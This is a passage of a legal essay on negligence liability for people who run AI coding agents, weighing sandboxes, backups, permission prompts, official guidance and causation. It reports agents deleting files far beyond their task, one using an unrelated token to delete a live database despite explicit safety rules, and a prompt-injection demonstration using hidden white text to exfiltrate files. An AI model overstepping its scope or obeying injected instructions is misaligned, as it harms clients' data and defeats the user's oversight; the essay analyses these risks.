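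It still matters which miss rate a court accepts. In the $100,000 database example, suppose that all the risk comes from actions the checker is meant to stop. If the checker misses 17% of them, the programmer in auto mode faces a 0.17% chance of loss. A sandbox that removes nine tenths of that risk saves $153 a year, which is less than its $300 cost, so omitting it is not negligent. If the checker misses 54%, the sandbox saves $486 and omitting it is negligent. This dispute will be common because auto mode is now the usual default in Claude Code. Anthropic's description of auto mode as no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure helps the claimant a little.

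Yang and colleagues also found that adding one statement of scope to each request was a less burdensome precaution than any setting. One such statement said that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named person and project. With these statements, the checkers allowed between 8% and 26% of the same out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% or 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statement included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

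That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, and a real user has to know the limits before writing them down. But a user who knows them can write the sentence in a minute, so leaving it out is hard to justify by Hand's reasoning. The person who told an agent to "clean up old branches" could have added "only mine, and only on this machine". Omitting those words seems more careless to me than most choices of permission mode.

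### What a sandbox costs and prevents

The $300 figure for the sandbox needs the same scrutiny, because at $80 an hour it covers less than four hours of work a year. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Zhong and colleagues attributed 41 reports partly to sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or software builds, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to disable it. If a sandbox costs the programmer $1,000 a year, omitting it is not negligent even with the $100,000 database at stake.

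A sandbox can save time because an agent inside one needs less supervision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that approving sandboxed commands automatically cuts the number of permission prompts by 84%. A programmer who would otherwise spend $3,200 worth of time a year answering prompts might save about $2,700, many times the cost of the sandbox. A user who has already turned off every prompt would spend time configuring the sandbox without saving any.

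The assumed 90% cut in risk is generous if the valuable files are inside the sandbox. In more than half of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the damage stayed within the project. If, as a rough guess, the sandbox prevents only the 42% of cases that spread further, it saves $420 a year on the $100,000 database, and omitting it is still negligent, though not by much.

### Backups and the size of the loss

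Everything so far has treated L as fixed. In practice it depends on what the user can restore.

In November 2026, law professor William Baude's agent deleted his syllabus and lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, Tom's Hardware reported. Cross (2026) adds in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Dropbox had kept a version history the agent could not access.

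Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) relayed a newspaper's claim that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished season of a reality series for the Swedish broadcaster TV4. TV4 denies this. Its investigation found human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026), and its programme director blamed a failed backup. The incident is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it is still good evidence about L, the size of the loss, which doesn't depend on who or what deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so the producers could recut the series, but they had to postpone it to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated a newspaper estimate of hundreds of days of lost work. At an illustrative 300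 days and $400 a day, that is $120,000. A working backup would have saved nearly all of it, and losing the raw footage too would have added the cost of filming again.

A backup is a precaution that reduces the size of a loss instead of its probability, so the test compares the expected loss with and without it. Suppose the programmer can back up the client's database for $200 a year, and restoring it would cost $3,000. The backup reduces the expected loss from $1,000 a year to $30. Omitting it is negligent because it saves $970 a year for $200. With the backup in place, the sandbox would save only $27 a year by preventing deletions, and the law would no longer require it for that purpose.

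Backups can fail, but with these figures, the backup would have to fail nearly a third of the time before the sandbox was worth adding. A programmer who has never tried to restore from the backup has little idea whether it fails that often. The backup must also be stored where the agent can't reach it, unlike the ones PocketOS reportedly lost.

Backups cannot undo a leak, so a user whose agent handles other people's medical or bank records still needs containment. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, the victim recovered easily in 31% of cases and with substantial effort in 29%. In the other 40%, at least some of the damage was permanent. That 40% is probably too high an estimate for all mishaps, since people rarely post about a file they quickly restored.

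A court should judge L, the size of the possible loss, as it looked before the accident. A programmer who had no backup but happens to find an old copy afterwards was still careless, although the client will have little damage to claim. The client might also have been able to make a backup more cheaply than the programmer, which matters when considering how liability affects the precautions each side takes.

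### Nobody knows the probabilities

The 1% and 0.1% figures in the worked case are invented, so someone could fairly object that the formula only makes a guess look like a calculation.

Hand had no figures to put into his formula, which he introduced with the words "Possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief." He relied on circumstances such as the crowded harbour, the short January days, the wartime haste and the crews constantly moving barges in and out. In a case about an AI agent, a court could likewise consider that the agent had a live database key, the instruction was vague, the server was shared and the user had gone to lunch. Most American juries never see the formula, because judges usually instruct them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

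A jury can also apply the test with very rough estimates of probability, by working out how much the precaution would have to reduce the risk. A sandbox that costs $300 a year and protects a $100,000 database is worth having if it prevents one loss in about 333 years of use. If the agent could cause a bodily injury worth $1 million in damages, one prevented injury in about 3,333 years is enough. For the $500 of replaceable data, the sandbox would have to cut the yearly chance of loss by 60 percentage points, which is possible only if the agent would otherwise destroy the data in most years.

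The objection holds for cases in the middle of the range. Whether a user in auto mode also needs a sandbox can depend on whether the checker misses 17% of dangerous actions or 54%, and published tests support both figures. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic tested a checker that ran on one model, and Yang and colleagues tested a later version that ran on another. A court would want figures for the version in use at the time of the accident, but may not get them. The claimant has the burden of proof, so the user wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

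Companies that run many agents can less easily claim they didn't know the risk. Anthropic built its test from its own staff's sessions, and another company with similar logs could estimate its own risk. If those logs show agents repeatedly trying to access the production database, the company will have trouble persuading a jury that the risk was unknowable. A hobbyist with one laptop has no such records and can more plausibly say they had to guess.

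## Custom, published guidance and warnings as evidence of reasonable care

No American statute requires the user of an agent to keep permission prompts on or to run the agent in a sandbox. Without such a rule, the jury decides what a reasonable person would have done, based on evidence from each side. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to derive the standard from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. This evidence may matter more than the cost-benefit test, because few juries will have the reliable failure rates that the test requires.

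### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A user who switched off the prompts will probably argue that most developers do the same. Custom is relevant because a practice that many careful people follow probably strikes a tolerable balance between burden and risk. Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third)* treats following a custom as evidence of care and departing from one as evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive.

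The leading case concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and an evening broadcast had predicted strong winds. Neither crew heard it, because the only radio sets aboard were the masters' own and didn't work. The tugs' owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Only one line supplied them to its tugs.

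Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, rejected that answer. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so courts must ultimately decide what is required. An adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave crews warnings they could not get otherwise. Hand also found no real custom to defer to, since some tugs had radios and some did not. Formally, he held the tugs unseaworthy, but later courts have treated his reasoning as a general rule of negligence.

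A sandbox is much like the radio. For most users it is cheap and works reasonably well, and some have adopted it, so a user cannot win merely by showing that others don't use one.

A permission prompt resembles the radio much less. Four other tows had taken shelter that day, and those masters who testified had received a milder forecast than the evening broadcast. The master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard that broadcast. Hand therefore had good evidence that a warning would have changed what the crews did. The evidence on prompts suggests that they often don't change what people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which replaced one ordinary prompt during a coding session with one showing a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal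 rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

A claimant will attack these figures because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result to justify making the checker the default. But even if real users caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them. A user in auto mode therefore has a stronger argument that prompts achieve little than that everybody skips them. The argument is weaker for a user who bypassed the checker as well as the prompts.

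### How many users skip prompts

Anthropic has the best usage data because it can count sessions. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Anthropic later reported that, by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

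The 62% figure is weaker evidence of a custom than it sounds, because it counts someone who clicked "don't ask again" once alongside someone who bypasses every check every day. All these figures come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. They also don't show whether the agent was in a container, and some users who started sessions in bypass mode may have isolated the agent first, as Anthropic advises. The data therefore support the claim that people commonly skip prompts, but not that they commonly do so without other safeguards.

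Other figures from the same research help the claimant. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching the work instead, so their practice does not help a user who left the agent running overnight.

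Marketing material is a poor substitute for this kind of data. Docker calls YOLO mode a standard toggle in most coding agents and cites a survey in which 84% of developers used or planned to use AI tools. The survey figure is traceable, but it measures interest in AI tools generally. The existence of a toggle doesn't show how many people use it. A court should give no weight to a percentage in a vendor's blog post if nobody can explain who collected the data and what they counted.

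Auto mode became Claude Code's default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans only on August 14, 2026, so the default gives little support to an argument from custom by a user whose agent caused harm before then. Even after that date, it is weaker evidence of reasonable care than a practice that careful users worked out for themselves, because a default mainly reflects the vendor's judgement.

### Published security guidance

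The claimant's best evidence may be official advice. The most detailed is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise operators to give an agent only the privileges its task needs and credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend isolating agents to limit the damage from a failure, keeping logs that the agent cannot alter, and having a human approve high-impact actions such as deleting critical records before the agent takes them. In one of their scenarios, an agent asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, much like the agent that deleted a user's remote branches.

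Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the advice recommends short-lived credentials, logging and a way to halt the agent at once. It also tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework, which weakens the case of a user whose only protection was auto mode's checker. Press reports differ on how far the advice requires a sandbox. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that agents should always run in one, whereas Mascellino presents robust sandboxes as a recommendation for higher-risk deployments. Opposing sides in a lawsuit could each cite one of these reports, so they would need the NCSC's full text to settle the question.

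The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and systems, making its actions traceable and requiring approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions. Organisations should also audit whether the people giving approval are still paying attention. IMDA updated the framework in May with case studies and new practices (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

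In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications. OWASP (2025) linked the risks to real incidents, including leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the list also covers excessive privileges and running code without isolation or review. The security company Aikido highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task.

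In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing much of its advice on agents. In November it released a draft report on attacks against agentic systems, with comments open until December 18 (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a NIST blog series on how agents should identify themselves and get authorisation. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is finished and covers technical controls, monitoring, preserving evidence and shutting agents down. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so it fits a small business poorly.

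| Guidance | Intended readers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | General advice, with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice |
| UK NCSC, August 2026 | Designers and operators in organisations of every size, according to the accountancy body ICAEW | Interim advice, pending formal guidance |
| IMDA | Organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought | Voluntary framework, open to revision |
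| OWASP | Mainly developers and security teams | Nonprofit's list of risks |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and possibly those that deploy them | Ten voluntary practices |

None of these documents binds a private user on its own, although a client could make one binding by writing it into a contract. A claimant would normally use them through an expert witness to show that security specialists knew of the risk and recommended a practical precaution. The advice is most persuasive where the publishers agree. They broadly agree on restricting what an agent can reach, and the government agencies and IMDA also want a human to approve actions, but only the most dangerous ones. A user who ran an agent in a sandbox and kept approval prompts only for irreversible steps could cite most of this guidance in their defence.

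Some of the advice is stricter than negligence law. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now and putting containment ahead of efficiency. Under negligence law, efficiency is a legitimate reason for taking a risk, so a company is not careless merely because it lets an agent work on something sensitive. A jury should also judge an accident by what a reasonable user could have known at the time, and a user in February 2026 could not have read the joint guidance, which came out that May.

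### Breaking a safety statute

A statute can have a much stronger effect than guidance. Under negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety statute without a good excuse has breached the standard of care, and the jury does not separately decide whether the conduct was reasonable. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required died in a collision with a car. Judge Cardozo held that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it.

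Under Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third)*, violating a statute is negligence per se only if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. The claimant must still prove that the violation caused the harm. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence, or as creating a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

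No such statute covers most accidents with agents. Laws on particular kinds of data may be an exception. If a clinic's agent leaks patient records, for example, the clinic may have violated federal health-privacy rules, though American courts disagree on whether such a violation supports negligence per se.

The EU AI Act comes closer to naming precautions for agents. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants could qualify, but one that edits code or tidies files usually would not. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activities, so hobbyists have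 no duties under Article 26.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A claimant relying on Article 26 would have to check which timetable was in force on the day of the accident.

Even when the duties apply, the effect of a breach on a damages claim depends on national law. German law makes people liable for harm they cause by culpably breaking a statute that protects others, so a German court would have to decide whether Article 26 is such a statute. The Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts sometimes presume causation after a breach, but withdrew it in 2025. In England the Act is not domestic law, and even breaking a domestic statute is not automatically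 negligence. An American court is unlikely to base negligence per se on a European statute, although an expert might cite Article 26 as another published standard.

### What vendor warnings prove

A vendor's warning is evidence of what the user knew, or would have known by paying reasonable attention to the product. The word "dangerously" in Claude Code's bypass flag is the clearest example. The names in other products are weaker evidence. `--allow-all` describes the setting without calling it dangerous, `--yolo` is a joking name, and Cursor's "auto-run" sounds like a convenience. The user may not have seen the name at all if a colleague wrote the script that starts the agent. The claimant would then have to rely on the documentation and argue that a reasonable person reads it before giving software access to a live database.

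A vendor's reassurance also counts as evidence of reasonable care. Anthropic told its users that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In an evaluation it commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Someone who read this and left auto mode on for ordinary coding was following the vendor's advice. The reassurance is much weaker evidence for a user whose agent wiped a client's live database, because Anthropic still advised human review for that kind of work.

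A warning does not by itself set the standard of care. Vendors have their own reasons to warn broadly, including shifting blame, and a reasonable person doesn't obey every caution in a manual. A specific warning about the thing that went wrong is harder to dismiss. It may also help show that the user accepted the danger, which is a separate defence.

A company's own rules, like a vendor's warning, can be used as evidence of reasonable care. Och expects claimants to cite internal AI policies and public statements about best practice to show what the standard is. If a firm forbids bypass mode on laptops with client data but never checks whether its staff comply, the policy shows that the firm recognised the risk and thought the precaution practical. Och advises companies to keep such policies realistic and put them into practice, rather than go without them.

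### Hobbyists, professionals and companies

The law applies an objective standard to ordinary people. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages, ignored warnings that it might catch fire and said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. The court refused to ask whether he had acted honestly to the best of his own judgement, because that would make the standard as variable as "the length of the foot of each individual". A hobbyist's sincere belief that an agent would never delete anything important would likewise not be enough to show reasonable care.

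Inexperience is generally no excuse. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. But the standard depends on the task. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that later came off in a visitor's hand, causing the visitor to fall. The same court held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small domestic job, not the standard a professional would have owed under a contract, and found him not liable.

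The standard for a hobbyist is that of a reasonably competent person using an agent for the same kind of task. If the agent is reorganising holiday photographs, the standard may require little more than a backup. If the agent is tidying a home network that includes a relative's fall alarm, a competent amateur would exclude the alarm or test it afterwards.

Under Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, courts should hold people with above-average skills and knowledge to a higher standard. A professional developer is therefore judged as someone who knows what a production credential is and how to keep it away from an agent. In England, custom may help professionals more. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts is not negligent, and English courts have extended this test to other professions. Since *Bolitho v City and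 Hackney* (1997), the practice must also withstand logical analysis. Leaving a live database key within an unsupervised agent's reach might fail that test, however many developers do it. American courts give medical custom similar weight but have mostly declined to treat programmers as professionals in this sense, so *The T.J. Hooper* is the better guide for developers in the United States.

A company with a security team knows more than an individual and can take precautions more cheaply, because it can configure a sandbox once and spread the cost over hundreds of developers. Anthropic lets administrators set a default permission mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode, and Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees this way. A company with that control cannot easily describe an unsafe setting as one engineer's private choice. It can also reasonably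 follow more of the published guidance, including monitoring agents continuously and naming a person responsible for each one.

Individual users can rightly object that much of this guidance sets an impossible standard for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic proof of an agent's identity, exercises in which testers attack the system, and several independent monitoring systems. No reasonable freelancer does all of that to protect a client's small website, and a jury that treated these recommendations as a checklist would hold an individual to the standard of a government department.

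The objection doesn't justify ignoring the guidance, since omitting one precaution can be enough to breach the duty of care. A freelancer doesn't need a security team to remove an unneeded database key or turn on a sandbox that comes with the product. If they skipped those steps, the fact that they couldn't afford the other precautions does little to excuse them.

An individual can also give an agent a smaller task. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's advice that an agent is not ready for deployment if its operator cannot understand, monitor or contain it. A volunteer who cannot contain an agent can still use it to draft a charity's newsletter without connecting it to the donor database.

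## Foreseeability and causation when the agent does something unexpected

A claimant who proves that the user was careless must still connect that carelessness to the loss. This can be difficult when an agent does something that nobody asked for and its user had never seen before. The dispute will usually come down to three questions:

- But-for cause: would the loss have happened even if the user had taken the missing precaution?
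- Scope of risk: is the loss the kind of harm that made it careless to omit that precaution?
- Superseding cause: did a later act by someone else, such as an attacker, displace the user's responsibility?

American judges often treat scope of risk and superseding cause together as "proximate cause". Both depend on which precaution was missing, so a user may be liable for leaving out a sandbox but not for switching off approval prompts.

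### Would the precaution have prevented the loss?

In *New York Central v. Grimstad* (1920), a barge captain fell overboard and drowned. The railroad that owned the barge had not put life preservers on it. The captain's wife ran to fetch a rope, but he had disappeared by the time she returned. A federal appeals court threw out the jury's award because nobody could show that she would have reached a life buoy in time, that he would have caught it or that it would have saved him.

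A claimant who relies on a missing permission prompt must similarly prove that the program would have asked about the command that caused the harm, that the prompt would have revealed the danger, and that the user would have read it and refused.

Statistics can help to show what a precaution would probably have done. Suppose it cuts the chance of a loss from P₀ to P₁ and never causes a loss itself. The share of losses it would have prevented is

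(P₀ − P₁) / P₀

The claimant must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented this particular loss. Without better evidence, this means the precaution must prevent more than half of such losses. The test for breach is different, because a cheap precaution can be worth taking even if it prevents only a minority of losses. The illustrative figures for the freelance programmer with a client's $100,000 database show the difference.

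| Omitted precaution | Yearly chance of loss | Share of losses prevented | Negligent to omit? | But-for cause, on these figures alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 1% to 0.1% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt before live-database commands only | 1% to 0.7% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Approving every action | 1% to 0.6% | 40% | No | No |

The programmer was careless to omit the prompt before commands on the live database, but on these figures the client could not recover damages for that omission, because the prompt would have prevented only three in ten losses.

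That result is odd because the programmer could leave out a worthwhile precaution indefinitely and never owe damages. Some courts soften the rule. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital gave her twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court reasoned that when conduct is careless because it raises the chance of a particular harm, and that harm occurs, a court can infer causation unless the defendant produces evidence against it. Many states also award damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical cases, though they have rarely extended this to other kinds of loss.

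Anthropic's experiment with paid testers partly supports the user, because the automatic checker blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers refused. A user who left the checker on can argue that prompts would probably have changed nothing. A user who bypassed the checker as well has a weaker argument, at least if the command that caused the harm was clearly dangerous. For less obvious mistakes, the checker may not have helped either, since Yang and colleagues found that it often approved actions that went beyond the user's instructions.

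Judges are reluctant to decide a case on percentages when they have evidence about the accident itself. In cases involving agents, that evidence often includes the exact command.

### Mike Wolak's report and two other deletions

In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported on GitHub that Claude Code had deleted every file his account owned. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a deletion that started at the root of the file system, the folder that contains everything else. The log showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the command reached system files his account could not delete. Wolak said he was not running Claude Code with the flag that skips permissions. Anthropic labelled the report as a bug and a security matter, but the label doesn't confirm his account of what happened.

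Docker attributes the loss to a permission system that let Wolak approve the command without detecting how destructive it would become. That explanation is partly a guess, because the log kept the command's output but not the command, according to *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, a developer's blog post about the flag. The absence of the flag doesn't prove that Wolak saw a prompt. He may have approved something that looked harmless, an earlier standing approval may have covered the command, or a defect may have let it run without a prompt.

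Suppose another user turns the prompts off and loses a client's files to the same command. If a prompt would have shown something harmless, or a defect would have kept it from appearing, turning the prompts off did not cause the loss. If a standing approval explains what happened to Wolak, a fresh prompt might have saved the client's files. If it remains unclear which explanation is right, the doubt favours the user.

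A sandbox would probably have made a difference whichever explanation is right, unless the client's files were in the project folder and the agent could change them there. In that case, the claimant would need to point to another precaution, such as a backup or read-only access.

There is less doubt about the command in a second report, a post on Cursor's forum titled *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. It describes a June 2026 incident in which a user with auto-run on asked an agent to move a folder to another drive. The agent moved the folder and then tried to delete the empty original. Its command named the correct folder, but Windows misread the nested quotation marks around the name and ran the deletion on the whole C: drive. The user lost about 200 GB of data and had to reinstall Windows.

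A prompt would have shown the correct folder next to the agent's description of the task, removing an empty desktop folder, so a careful user would very likely have approved it. A Cursor representative said the account matched a known problem on Windows, though the company had not yet examined the user's records. The representative nevertheless recommended turning on prompts for every command, but later conceded that users tend to confirm them by reflex.

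Prompts look more useful in the case of a Mac user who asked Claude Code in December 2025 to clean up an old project. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home directory. The blog post on the flag treats this accident as the flag's best-known failure. A prompt would have displayed the full command, and a user who read to the end of it could have stopped it. A jury would have to decide whether this user would have read that far.

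### Foreseeing the type of harm

Foreseeability at the duty stage concerns a whole class of cases. At the later proximate-cause stage, the jury compares the actual accident with the risks that made the user's conduct careless. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third)* limits liability to harms that result from those risks. In a standard illustration, an adult hands a child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, not because the child might drop it, so the adult is not liable for the bruised foot.

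The claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion, and was severely burned. The House of Lords accepted that nobody would have expected an explosion, but held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

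If claimants had to show that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable, almost every claim would fail, because any accident looks unlikely when described in enough detail. No ordinary user could have predicted that nested quotation marks would redirect a deletion to the whole drive. The foreseeable danger is that an agent with permission to delete things will delete the wrong ones, and a sandbox guards against that even if nobody knows how the mistake will happen.

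But the type of harm can't be so broad that it covers everything an agent might do. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul a nearby wharf, but on the evidence in that case nobody could have foreseen that it would catch fire on the water. The Privy Council held that the ship's charterer was not liable for the fire damage. Suppose a user gives an agent a database key it doesn't need, and the agent runs a long but otherwise harmless search that overheats a faulty server, starting a fire that injures a technician. The injury would not have happened without the key, but giving the agent the key was risky because the agent might delete or leak the data. The user would have a good argument that the fire is outside the scope of that risk.

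It is harder to decide whether deletion and disclosure fall within the same risk. If a claimant complains only of a missing backup, the risk shown is permanent loss, which does not cover a leak because a backup would not prevent one. The claimant can more easily bring both harms within the risk by complaining that the agent had unrestricted access to files and the network.

### Selbst's argument about unforeseeable errors

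Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that users may be unable to foresee or prevent an AI's particular errors, and that injured people will then regularly go uncompensated. The article mainly concerns tools that advise a person, such as software that recommends a treatment to a doctor.

Selbst starts from the rule that negligence law holds people liable only for harm that greater care could have prevented. The law limits liability to foreseeable harm partly because nobody can predict every consequence of their actions. People adopt advisory AI because it finds patterns that humans cannot, so they often cannot tell its mistakes from its insights. A doctor, for example, cannot guard against an error that looks like the surprising advice the tool was bought to give. Selbst concludes that negligence law stops working if unforeseeable errors become normal.

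Selbst starts from the view that users should still owe reasonable care, and objects to letting them avoid it by "buying a fancier computer". Selbst thought courts might not adapt unless legislation required AI systems to be transparent and interpretable.

Publicised accidents have since weakened the argument that destructive actions by agents are unforeseeable. A post by Willison (2025) in July of that year included a programmer's account of an agent that wiped a production database password and locked the programmer's network. Wolak's report followed in October and the Mac deletion in December. In early 2026, according to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov let Anthropic's Cowork agent delete temporary Office files from his wife's desktop, and it deleted 15 years of family photographs, which he recovered from iCloud. The blog post that describes Wolak's log also reports that the developer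 James McAulay lost about 11 GB in January 2026 despite telling Cowork to retain user data.

Similar reports involve servers that businesses rely on. *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes an accident in May 2026 on a Windows server where the agent had administrator rights. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes a deletion that destroyed live databases in a Linux environment and then spread to several unrelated projects on the host computer's Windows drives. These reports are mostly users' own accounts, and some technical details may be wrong, but they still gave other users reason to expect that an agent could delete far more than its task required.

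Unwanted deletion also differs from the advice Selbst had in mind. Selbst treats the AI in self-driving cars as a special case that people can oversee reliably, and unwanted deletion is more like bad driving than a surprising diagnosis, because people can recognise a missing home directory as an error without understanding the model. More importantly, the user can reduce the danger without predicting the error, by limiting the agent's access before it starts.

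Selbst's argument remains strong for mistakes that look like competent work. Suppose an agent tidying a clinic's records merges two patients with the same name, and a doctor later relies on the combined history. A sandbox would not help, because changing those records was the agent's job, and a person checking thousands of merges might miss the bad one. Selbst identifies human limits in dealing with machines as a separate obstacle for negligence law. For example, one commenter quoted in the blog post estimated that Claude asked for about 100 approvals an hour, too many to evaluate properly.

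Foreseeability also depends on the date of the accident. A hobbyist in July 2025 had much less warning than a professional in December 2026. Jurors may not allow for that difference. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A defendant can fairly reply that accidents look more predictable afterwards.

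### Prompt injection as an intervening crime

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a supplier's document, and an accountant's agent follows them and sends the attacker a customer's bank records. The accountant will probably blame the attacker, who committed a crime and deliberately caused the leak.

The English Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole jewellery and clothes. The court held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Under the American version of this rule, in section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*, a crime does not relieve someone of liability if the chance of that crime is one of the dangers that made their conduct careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took the same approach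 to the data thieves in *Dittman*.

The accountant's crucial decision was to give an agent access to private records and outside documents, along with a way to send data out. This combination is dangerous because of prompt injection, so such an attack will seldom be a superseding cause. The attacker is also liable, but the customer may never identify them.

But-for causation may be harder to prove. The blog post on the flag describes a January 2026 demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a Word document, using tiny white text on a white background. The instructions could make Claude upload sensitive files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload used an Anthropic address that the network rules already allowed, and no command looked suspicious.

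If the accountant's records left by this route, a sandbox with the same network rules would not have stopped them, and prompts might not have either. The customer would do better to argue that the accountant should have kept the bank records away from an agent that was reading outside documents, or cut off its network access entirely.

The attacker's conduct can still put the harm outside the foreseeable risk. If an accountant's agent leaks a customer's home address and the attacker uses it to find and assault the customer, the accountant could argue that only fraud was foreseeable. A women's shelter whose agent leaked a resident's address could not plausibly argue this, because violence is the obvious reason to keep residents' addresses secret. If the attacker exploited a flaw that no one knew about and the accountant took reasonable precautions, the accountant also has a defence, because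 they were probably not careless.

### Can "the agent went rogue" be a defence?

A user might make the same argument when there is no outside attacker, saying that the agent itself broke the chain of causation by disobeying instructions. The PocketOS deletion tests this argument. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the agent met a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The agent violated the company's explicit safety rules, but the token already had permission to delete the volume, and the cloud platform did not ask for confirmation.

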